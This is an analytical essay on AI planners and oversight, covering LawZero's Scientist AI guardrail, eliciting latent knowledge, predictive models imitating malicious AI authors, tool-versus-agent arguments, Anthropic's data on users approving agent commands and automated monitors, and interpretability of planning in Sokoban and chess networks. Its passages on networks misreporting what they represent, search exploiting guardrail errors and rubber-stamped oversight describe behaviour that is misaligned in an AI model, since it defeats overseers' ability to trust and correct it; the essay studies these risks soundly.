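LawZero does not appear to have published any experiment with a trained Scientist AI predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces the paper, describes experiments that LawZero proposes to run. LawZero's *Research* describes an experiment on ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers masked or added noise to some of a model's internal activity at one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had changed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. Because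 masking is sometimes used in training, this suggests that a model might be able to tell training from use, but it doesn't test the bound. Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components of the design at scale.

### Whether answers report what the network represents

The guardrail depends on the predictor's answers about harm. A network might represent internally that an action is harmful and still answer that it is safe. In a 2021 report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the problem of getting a network's answers to match what it represents internally, which they called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

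*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a model that predicts what a camera in a diamond vault will show. A thief steals the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The model may represent the theft, since it has to predict everything that affects the image. People then train it to answer "is the diamond still there?" on cases they have labelled. It could learn to report what it represents, or to report what a person watching the screen would believe. Both give the same answers whenever the labels are correct, so the training data can't distinguish them.

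Scientist AI addresses the problem through the format of its data, in which "the diamond is in the vault" and "a guard reported that the diamond is in the vault" are different statements with separate probabilities. A question in factual form is about the first. The predictor also has to use the truth of such statements to explain records. If the diamond's absence would explain a broken lock, an alarm and a later insurance claim, those records become harder to explain when the predictor takes "the diamond is in the vault" to mean "the guard thinks so".

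In his talk, Bengio claimed only a partial solution. He proposed treating the predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argued that with enough data and computing power, people could trust its "true" and "false" answers, though it might answer "unknown" to a question it could have worked out. Future harm is usually uncertain, so people would ask a question with a definite answer, such as whether the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95. If the predictor couldn't tell whether an action was safe, people would not take that action.

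This is useful for a guardrail, but the guarantee holds only on average. In the 2026 paper, a failure occurs when, for instance, the predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% while the posterior gives it less than 90%. The share of failures falls to zero as training continues, if the predictor converges as assumed. Some failures remain at any finite stage of training, and they could be in the unfamiliar situations where a guardrail matters most.

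In answer to a question, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meaning of an intermediate statement might drift. For example, "the road is open" could come to mean "the county website would call the road open". River gauges and travel times would usually expose the difference. But there may be no such measurements for the questions people most need the predictor to answer, such as whether a plan leaves people in control ten years from now.

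Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully solved ELK. A network could hold beliefs that it can't express as statements, or contain a search process that produces coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such a process would either show up in the explanations or require coordinated errors, which the bound is supposed to make improbable. Their answer to the unsolved part of ELK therefore depends on R_shell and C_bad being small.

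### Predicting what other AIs will write

An accurate predictor with no goals can still produce dangerous output because of what it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses giving a predictive model a context and having it predict what comes next, such as the text of a future paper that solves a hard research problem. If powerful AIs might exist by then, the most likely author of such a paper may be an AI, perhaps one with harmful aims. An accurate prediction would reproduce whatever that AI would write, including any attempt to manipulate its readers.

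Asking a predictor for better work makes it more likely to produce what a malicious AI would write. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a malicious AI wrote a given paper, and that such an AI produces a brilliant solution half the time, while people do so once in 1,000 attempts. If the paper is brilliant, the chance that the AI wrote it is 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or 83%. If the user asks only for a competent paper, which the AI produces 90% of the time and people 30% of the time, the chance is about 3%.

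Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggested asking for work that people could plausibly have done, and describing situations in which powerful AI is unlikely. This reduces the risk but also limits how far the answers can exceed human ability, and exceeding it is a large part of the reason for building such a model.

Scientist AI partly answers this objection. Its users would normally ask whether a claim is true, not what a future author would write, so a paper written by a malicious AI would only be evidence that somebody made the claim. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues also consider a posterior that explains its data by a hidden malicious agent. They argue that modelling such an agent isn't the same as being one. People could find the agent by asking for the predictor's explanations. The predictor would also expect harm from the agent, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

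The reply works well when people already have a claim or plan to evaluate. But a planner also needs a source of candidate plans. If the scaffold gets them by asking what a brilliant future engineer would propose, the original problem returns, and the guardrail has to catch the bad plans.

### Building a planner from the predictor

The predictor could take the place of `predict`, the function that worried Tallinn in Karnofsky's 2011 program. A minimal scaffold might look like this:

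```
for each candidate plan a:
    if Q(H | do(a)) is too high:  skip a
    score = Q(goal is reached | do(a))
report the plan with the highest score
```

This removes the 2011 version's ambiguity between carrying out an action and announcing it, because do(a) and do(report a) are separate queries and an auditor can see which one the code uses.

But the 2026 bound covers the predictor answering questions through its guardrail, not a planner like this one. It excludes agentic scaffolds, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions and deployments in which several predictors interact. Tallinn's "master" program could request harmful steps from an honest predictor and carry them out, unless the guardrail happened to prevent this.

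The exclusion of scaffolds matters because a search through many plans will also find the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the predictor wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000. Someone who submits ten plans will probably not encounter this error, but a search that considers a million harmful plans will find about 100 that pass. The program then reports the plan that scores best, which could be one of those 100. Bengio said in his talk that agents built around the predictor would have to be designed not to exploit weaknesses in the guardrail, and that he had plans for this.

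LawZero's first product would be simpler than a planner. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models. The guardrail would have to become more capable as agents do, since Bengio said in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that it must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch and a predictor that estimates the patch's benefits and harms before anyone deploys it. It also recommends other checks that are partly independent of the predictor, which would help if the predictor and the agent's search failed on the same plan.

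The post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the answer to "how can cancer be cured?" might include building an agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold that answer, but only if the designers defined H broadly enough to cover the harm the agent might do, and the predictor detected the danger in what may look like an ordinary engineering step.

The critic also doubts that a system can learn causes without acting, because a correlation in fixed data usually fits several causal explanations. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, for example that causes generally come before effects, and that people usually describe causes correctly. The critic answered that such a system would only index human knowledge. This answer seems too strong, since a dataset can include the results of randomised trials and other experiments, which are evidence about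 causes no matter who ran them. But a fixed dataset can't settle a question that needs a new experiment. In this design, the scaffold or a person would have to run the experiment, and the predictor would learn from the result in a later training run. The critic expects developers who let their systems explore for themselves to stay ahead.

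## The argument that question-answering planners will lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argued that people will choose AIs that act over tools of every kind, because a system that only computes answers will be less valuable and less intelligent.

The argument is that people will prefer agents to question-only planners, which is often confused with the claim that a question-only planner is impossible. If people could build a strong question-only planner but would rather have an agent, laws, prices and liability could change their choice. But a rule against agents would also be a rule against strong planners if strong planning required acting in the world.

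### What a person in the loop costs

The economic half of Branwen's argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that limits how much a process speeds up when only one part gets faster. Suppose software takes nine hours to produce a plan and an engineer takes one hour to check it. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the job takes about 1.09 hours instead of 10, and the engineer's check accounts for nearly all of that time. Skipping the check would have saved a tenth of the time with the original software, but with the faster software it would make the process about 12 times faster. The incentive to remove the engineer therefore grows as the planner improves.

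Branwen's clearest example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, improving the program can at most double the speed of decisions. That limit still applies, and so does the danger of software trading too fast for people to catch its mistakes in time. Branwen mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software ran up losses before its staff could find the problem, but thinks no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people in the loop.

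Human review delays a project proportionally much less when the work itself is slow. A week spent checking a plan for a power grid that takes two years to build adds about 1% to the schedule.

People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", people play with help from chess programs. According to Branwen, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, and later players won by picking among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. This is good evidence about chess, where the rules define winning. But an engineer who reviews a grid plan also decides whether its results are worth having, and a stronger planner doesn't remove the need for that judgement.

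Branwen's evidence on military drones is weaker. He describes an air force with too few pilots to oversee its drones, and signs that the pilots' oversight was turning into rubber-stamping. This shows pressure toward autonomy, but he allows that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents.

YouTube's recommendation system is a more awkward case for defenders of tools. It only displays videos, and the viewer decides what to watch. Google replaced a version that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its choices. Branwen quotes the lead researcher, who called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that it could lead users "toward a different state". Training now selected recommendations for their effect on the viewer, so commercial pressure produced steering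 without giving the system any new way to act.

Branwen suspects that Google Maps has also changed from a tool into something like an agent. He presumes that Google constantly tests versions of it on users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. If so, the change came from the kind of version selection that LawZero's training rules forbid.

### Systems that choose what to learn from

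As part of the technical half of the argument, Branwen gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decide to do nothing except communicate. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to hold back. The proof compares only the best possible systems of each kind and does not show how large any gap between them is. It also gives little reassurance about safety, since an agent that could hold back may still act.

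The rest of his case is that a system gains a lot by making choices while it computes and learns. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to compute, and which examples to train on. Other programs can choose the network's settings and even its design.

Choosing its own examples can greatly reduce the amount of data a planner needs. Suppose it needs to know at what river level, between 0 and 100 centimetres, the road from Colne to Dale floods. If it can ask the county about days it chooses, it starts with a day when the river stood at 50 centimetres, halves the range with each answer, and finds the level to within a centimetre in seven questions. With records of random days, it may need a hundred or more.

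But these are actions only in a loose sense. A* also chooses what to compute next, and it is still a tool because it only outputs a route. A tool in Karnofsky's sense can direct its own attention, decide how long to run and request particular records, as long as people carry out any actions in the world.

AlphaGo is a harder case. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which Branwen says brought it to professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, because it could try positions that no human game contained. It had to act to learn this, but only on a simulated board. Once trained, it could display its preferred move for a person to play. So the example supports letting a system act during training more than letting the finished system act.

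Many subjects have no adequate simulator, so finding out how a drug affects patients, or how customers respond to a new electricity tariff, requires an experiment. A question-answering planner can recommend the experiment and wait for the results, but it will learn more slowly than an agent that can start the experiment itself.

Learning only from records also leaves gaps. In a losing ladder in Go, a player keeps extending a chain of stones that the opponent will capture anyway. Good players don't play these out, so records of their games contain few examples, and Branwen reports that networks trained only on such records can respond badly to one. A planner trained on records of what people have done could have the same trouble with plans unlike anything people have tried. This part of the argument still seems right, and it matters most for designs such as LawZero's, which learn only from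 a fixed dataset.

Recent experiments show how much a system can achieve when it runs its own tests. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes giving a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about $18,000.

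The method didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen both the problem and the scoring. Anthropic also compared the agents with people rather than with a tool that proposed the same experiments for people to run, so the comparison doesn't measure what acting adds.

### Karnofsky's prediction and what developers built

Karnofsky claimed in 2012 that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default. General-purpose language models later reached the public mainly as chatbots that answered questions. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum discussion, one commenter credited him with partly foreseeing this. But the commenter thought Branwen's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were turning the chatbots into agents as fast as they could.

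Anthropic reports that its staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots between 2023 and 2025, then used agents that could write and edit whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, it says, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase.

Claude used to suggest code for engineers to paste, and in 2025 it began to run code itself. This change comes close to a natural experiment. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and Anthropic dates their rise to 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. The models also improved greatly over those years, so the ability to run code can't explain the whole increase, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in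 productivity.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. This is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where the AI does large parts under close direction, and none was at level 5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic based the figures on internal records, including Slack messages.

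These figures all come from Anthropic and describe a product it sells, and an AI company is likely to adopt agents sooner than most. There are some signs of wider use. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, produces 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Economic research by Anthropic found that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

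Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents built on its models and found that nearly half were in software engineering, with no other field above a few percent. Software suits agents unusually well because they can test their own work and people can often undo it. Agent use so far is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people would hand agents control of a power grid.

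Karnofsky was right that calculation can be separated from execution, since the same model can answer questions in a chat window or drive an agent. But his forecast of which version developers would favour has done badly. His procedure allowed for more automation once people trusted the planner. Users have automated more as they gained experience, but without the fixed display and repeated inspection that were supposed to establish that trust.

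### How people use the power to approve

For a long time, Claude Code's default settings required the user to approve each action. This is looser than Karnofsky's restriction, because the agent acts as soon as the user agrees, but it shows how people use a veto when they have to review actions all day.

Many users switch off the approval step. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, but an interruption only helps if the user notices the problem in time, whereas a planner that can't act has to wait for a person to carry out its plan.

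The same study found some form of human involvement in 67% of actions on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Claude made these classifications without access to any review that customers carried out elsewhere.

Users who keep the prompts on come to approve requests routinely. They approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence, because most commands are harmless. For a better test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

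The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also published the result when it announced that an automated check would replace most permission requests, and the result helps justify that change. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain if people were reading each command.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes Claude Code's Plan Mode, which shows the user the agent's intended course of action and lets them edit or approve it before anything happens. This is close to Karnofsky's interface, except that the agent then carries out the plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. This is encouraging for Karnofsky because it suggests that people read plans and have opinions about them. But users may reject a plan simply because it isn't what they wanted,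 and the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous plans they approve.

At a large enough scale, nobody can review every step. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, and Mint reports that the company analysed more than a billion of their decisions from that month. At ten seconds per decision, reviewing them all would take about 17,000 people working full time for a month. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens. Another automated system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

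Human review of finished code has run into the same limit. Anthropic says such review has become a bottleneck, cites Amdahl's law as the reason, and now has Claude read every proposed change before it can be merged. This closely matches what Branwen predicted.

Step-by-step approval is therefore a poor restriction when users can turn it off and the agent works faster than they can read. A planner that cannot act would have no approval setting to turn off. People could still fall into the habit of running its commands without reading them, because pasting a command is as easy as clicking "approve", and Branwen expected people to check a tool's answers less the more they trusted it.

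### Many bounded services instead of one agent

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputes the assumption that general ability requires a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a defined task, such as translation. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection can keep expanding to cover new tasks. The collection as a whole has general ability even if no single part does.

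For a power grid, one service might forecast demand, another propose designs, and a third search those designs for faults, while engineers choose among the results. Some services, such as a self-driving car, can be agents, but their goals are bounded. Like the commenter who proposed planning for an obedient stand-in, Drexler would score advice by what would happen if the client followed it.

He also answers the economic argument by arguing that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its fastest loop, so oversight needn't slow basic research much. He sees little competitive pressure to hand over strategic decisions, and regards human oversight of design as a source of value. His answer fits slow, consequential decisions, such as approving a grid plan, much better than it fits trading.

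Drexler's reply succeeds only if dividing work into bounded tasks reduces performance only slightly, the decisions left to people are few enough for them to consider properly, and the combined services do not start to behave like an agent. Drexler says avoiding such behaviour needs further study. He also accepts that the services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons, as the YouTube example suggests.

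The first condition looks doubtful at present. In the agents that Anthropic describes, users give a whole task to a single model, which plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts. Drexler's modular systems may still be feasible, but the most visible products are not built that way.

The evidence better supports his view of strategic decisions, since people at Anthropic still choose the problems. Anthropic also tested whether its models could pick a better next step than its researchers had in past investigations, using another Claude model as the judge. In 129 cases where the researcher had taken a detour, the judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. In 127 cases where the researcher's choice was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These were steps within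 a project, not strategic decisions. But if the trend continues, companies will have a stronger reason to delegate the larger decisions as well.

### Choosing tools by rule

Another reply is to accept that markets favour agents and propose changing what markets reward. This can work only if developers can choose how autonomous a system is, however capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that they can, and the use of the same models in both chatbots and agents supports this.

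In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that the most dangerous AI systems are those that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. He would hold their developers strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm whether or not anyone proves them at fault. Systems that are weak, narrow or passive could qualify for ordinary liability instead. A company choosing between an agent and a question-only planner would then have to include the agent's possible harms in its cost estimate.

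Limits on computing power would reinforce this, initially set at 10^27 total arithmetic operations to produce any model output and 10^20 operations per second when a model is in use. Aguirre thinks governments could enforce these limits because so few companies design and make the necessary chips. He admits that restricting AI to tools would delay some benefits, including medical ones, and considers this a real drawback.

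At a minimum, the United States and China would each have to decide against building superintelligence, then join an agreement that both could verify. Anthropic is less confident about verification, saying that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Verification depends largely on whether inspectors can account for the chips, since even a hidden training run needs a great many.

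Computing power would also have to remain a fair guide to capability. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for the same image-recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to the most capable systems, a model trained at the computing limit five years from now would match one trained today with nearly 100 times as much computation. Regulators would have to lower the limits over time or test capabilities directly.

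"Passive" may be the hardest condition for a planner to meet. Aguirre concedes in a note that it may be hard to create a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous, and a few lines of scaffold code are often enough to make one autonomous. He suggests building oracles that avoid answering questions about what to do, but this would exclude planning oracles, because all their answers are about what to do. A law that permitted planning oracles would have to cover whoever connects one to the outside world. Aguirre's proposal for joint liability could help, since it would cover every party responsible for a system, but a court would still have to decide whether a company that sells plans is responsible for a customer's script that executes them.

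## Can planning be read inside small trained networks?

An interface can show how a trained network reached its plan only if somebody first finds the plan in the network's internal activity. Researchers have partly done this for networks that play Sokoban or chess. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had no such results in 2012, when they argued about whether people would be able to see inside an advanced planner.

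### What would count as planning

Good play doesn't show that a network plans. A chess network might sacrifice its queen because it has worked out the checkmate that follows, or because sacrifices tended to win in positions with a similar pattern of pieces. Planners usually improve with extra computing time, but a large collection of rules of thumb might too.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as a sequence of possible future actions. Under its definition, a network is planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts differently because of them. Earlier definitions also required an explicit world model, but the paper studies "model-free" systems, whose designers don't build one in.

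A probe can test whether a network represents future actions, and a causal intervention can test whether those representations affect what it does. Testing whether the network evaluates plans is harder, since researchers have to show that it dropped a plan because of the outcome the plan would lead to.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) set a stricter causal test for planning in systems that write text. They suppress the representation of a later word at an early point. They count the system as planning only if this changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and makes the later word disappear. If the representation matters only just before the later word, they call it improvisation. This matters for an inspectable interface because a system that improvises has no plan to read in advance.

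### Finding a plan in a Sokoban player

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The networks in these studies were trained on levels with four boxes and at most 8 × 8 squares to move in, or 10 × 10 counting the outer walls.

Bush and colleagues studied a 2019 network design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its three layers run three times before every move and carry information from one move to the next. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network learned to play from rewards alone, during 250 million moves of training.

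The researchers guessed that a planner for this game would track, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each has five possible labels (up, down, left, right and never). The correct label depends on what the network does later, so researchers can fill it in only after the game ends.

Their probe for a square multiplies the 32 numbers at that square by a set of learned weights for each label and picks the label with the highest total. With only 160 weights, it is far too small to solve the puzzle itself. Probes that read the network's activity did much better than probes that read the picture of the board, which suggests that the network had already computed the answers and the probe was only reading them out.

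Drawing the probes' outputs as arrows on the board gives something close to Karnofsky's display. The arrows mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets, though an arrow is sometimes missing. Over successive passes, routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples, the network starts on an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one.

These are only individual examples of what looks like evaluation. Bush and colleagues also made the player stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games. Over the 15 extra passes this allowed, the plan read out by the probes came to match the player's later actions more closely. So the network refines its plans when it has time, but this test doesn't show how it judges them.

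To test whether the plans affect behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long route, and tried to make the network take the long one. They added the probe's weights for the label "never" to the network's activity at squares along the short route, and the weights for a direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for 200 levels of each type.

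| Layer changed | Player takes long route | Same, with random weights | Box takes long route | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random results varied a lot between sets of weights, so the comparison for boxes in layer 1 is weak. The other comparisons are good evidence that the network acts on what the probes read.

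### How the network builds the plan

The probes show that a plan is present and has an effect, but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this in another DRC network, trained for 2 billion moves. They inspected all 96 of its channels by hand and could read most of them without a probe.

They call 59 of these "path channels". In a channel for pushing boxes right, a high number at a square means a box there will get pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network store two plans for one square, such as pushing one box right across it now and another down across it later.

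The network builds a route with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One set of kernels detects boxes and targets and switches on a path channel next to them. Other kernels then copy the activity to the neighbouring square, forward from a box or backward from a target. In the simplified example below, a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 7. An arrow marks activity in the channel for pushing right.

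```
square          1   2   3   4   5   6   7
at the start    →   ·   ·   ·   ·   →   target
after 1 copy    →   →   ·   ·   →   →   target
after 2 copies  →   →   →   →   →   →   target
```

Separate kernels handle corners by copying activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. Their weights are smaller, so the network tends to continue straight until something blocks the way.

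These copying kernels contain part of a world model. To place the arrow for the next push, the network has to represent where a push to the right leaves the box. It learned this rule during training. Walls add negative numbers to the path channels, and these numbers stop routes from passing through the walls.

The same negative numbers let the network abandon a dead end. In one 20 × 20 level, a route growing backward from the target goes straight on at a junction, because the straight kernels are stronger, and later runs into a wall. The negative number at the wall spreads back along the route and weakens it until the network switches to the other branch at the junction, which leads to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the number at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

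This is much better evidence of evaluation than pictures of changing arrows, because it identifies what makes the network drop a route and shows that removing that cause stops the network from dropping it. When the test was repeated on cases from 512 levels, making the negative number positive saved the neighbouring part of the plan in 85.1% of cases for the long-range channels, but in only 48.9% for the short-range ones, where negative numbers also have other uses.

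When two routes for a box are open, the short-range channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square, so a small advantage grows until only one direction stays active. After the researchers deleted the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

The plan for the boxes then passes to channels for the player's movement. Four other channels pick out the player's next move, and four more spread it across the whole board, where the final stage reads it. When the researchers changed these last four channels, the network made the move they had chosen 99.7% of the time.

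### What the Sokoban account can predict

Taufeeque and colleagues tested how much the network depends on the path channels by erasing what those channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute their contents from the current picture, but the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced the share by 10.5%. Some of the difference comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing 37 of them at random still reduced the share by 41.3%.

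They also used their account to fix a failure. The network was trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger boards its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. If each copy to the next square kept 80% of a signal's strength, only 3.5% would remain after 15 squares. Multiplying the copying weights by 1.2 would raise that 80% to 96%, leaving 54% after 15 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so the signal would grow with every copy.

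The real network is more complicated than this invented example but behaves similarly. When the researchers multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, it solved zigzag levels up to 25 × 25 instead of 15 × 15, and a level with a dead end at 40 × 40 instead of 20 × 20. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 board as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and shows a plan at 1.4 stuck in a loop, with chaotic activity. The network could run on large boards only after the researchers replaced its final stage with a small probe, which picks the same move as the original stage 77.9% of the time.

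Another test examined why the network prefers short routes. The network doesn't appear to compare lengths, even though training deducted 0.1 points for every step. Routes grow at a limited speed, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses its rival. When the researchers started the network with two partly built routes, each two squares from completion, it chose the 13-square route over the 7-square one.

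If an interface explained the network's usual choice with "this is the shortest route", the explanation would therefore be unfaithful, but it would still pass any check against the board. In this network, people could find the real cause by studying the mechanism. The difference between the stated reason and the real one is harmless in Sokoban, but a planner for a power grid might also have learned a substitute for the goal its designers rewarded, and ordinary tests might not reveal it.

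The account is incomplete. Twenty-one channels have no label, and the researchers can't explain when the network switches from one box to another or why a slight change to an obstacle sometimes changes the plan needlessly. So people can explain most of how the network finds a route but can't predict everything it will do, even though its final stage has only about 0.8 million weights.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

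Sokoban networks are small and exist mainly for research. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) reported the first strong evidence from a system built for another purpose, Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. The engine normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search, but the researchers studied the network alone, which has 109 million weights and chooses a move in a single pass.

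The network is a transformer, which keeps a separate set of numbers for each item in its input and uses components called attention heads to move information between items. In Leela, the items are the 64 squares of the board.

They started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning line. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version of it didn't, since those were more likely to need look-ahead. In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves.

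Their main technique, activation patching, compares two runs of the network. They changed one detail of the position so that the knight move no longer worked, then copied the network's activity at a single square from a run on the changed position into a run on the original. If the network became less confident in the knight move, that square held information the network needed. In the early layers, the square that mattered most was the one they had changed. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would land two moves later, and in the late layers it was g6.

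The same pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's destination square lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square that had been changed, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head seemed to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting just one of its values to zero, out of about 1.5 million such values in the network, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could identify the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

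This showed that Leela represents future moves and depends on them, but not that it compares different lines, as an evaluating planner would. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it does. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares of one line often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was only weakly readable.

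Cruz's other results make the mechanism look less general. The attention head Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first piece landed. It matters much less when the moves go to other squares, and for some kinds of puzzle no single head has a strong effect. Filtering raised the share of puzzles with this kind of capture from 47% in the original set to 83% in the set Jenner and colleagues studied.

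### A correct plan that the network doesn't follow

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more serious problem for predicting behaviour from a plan. They applied the network's final output stage to its earlier layers to see which move it would have made if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the network had the right answer at an intermediate layer, then replaced it with a wrong one in later layers.

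They collected 8,648 of these puzzles and repeated the tests from the 2024 study. The network still looked ahead. It represented the winning line, and disrupting that representation lowered the remaining probability on the correct move. But in 68.3% of the puzzles, the network had replaced the winning move with a quiet one, and most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice.

They suspected that the late layers had learned a general bias toward safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these puzzles. To test this, they adjusted the network's activity in a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

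An interface that displayed only Leela's look-ahead would therefore show a winning sacrifice in thousands of positions where the network chooses a different move. People would also need to understand how other influences on the output can override the plan, which Sandmann and colleagues can't yet explain precisely. Their result still favours inspecting the network's internals, because its outputs alone would suggest that it had not found the winning line.

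### What the researchers knew in advance

The table compares the five game studies. The last column lists work that people did themselves, which is a rough guide to how much effort a new network might take.

| Study | Network and task | What the findings account for | Work done by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | DRC, 3 layers of 32 channels; Sokoban | Changing the plan redirects the player in 90–99% of test levels and a box in 56–81% | Choosing two concepts; designing 50 levels |
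| Taufeeque and colleagues | DRC, 96 channels; Sokoban | How routes start, grow, stop and compete; 21 channels unexplained | Inspecting and labelling every channel |
| Jenner and colleagues | Leela, 109 million weights; 22,500 selected puzzles | Part of how the third move affects the first | Sorting 78 of 360 attention heads by the chess piece they follow |
| Cruz | Leela; puzzles up to seven moves long | Some longer and alternative lines, varying by type of puzzle | Devising a classification of puzzles |
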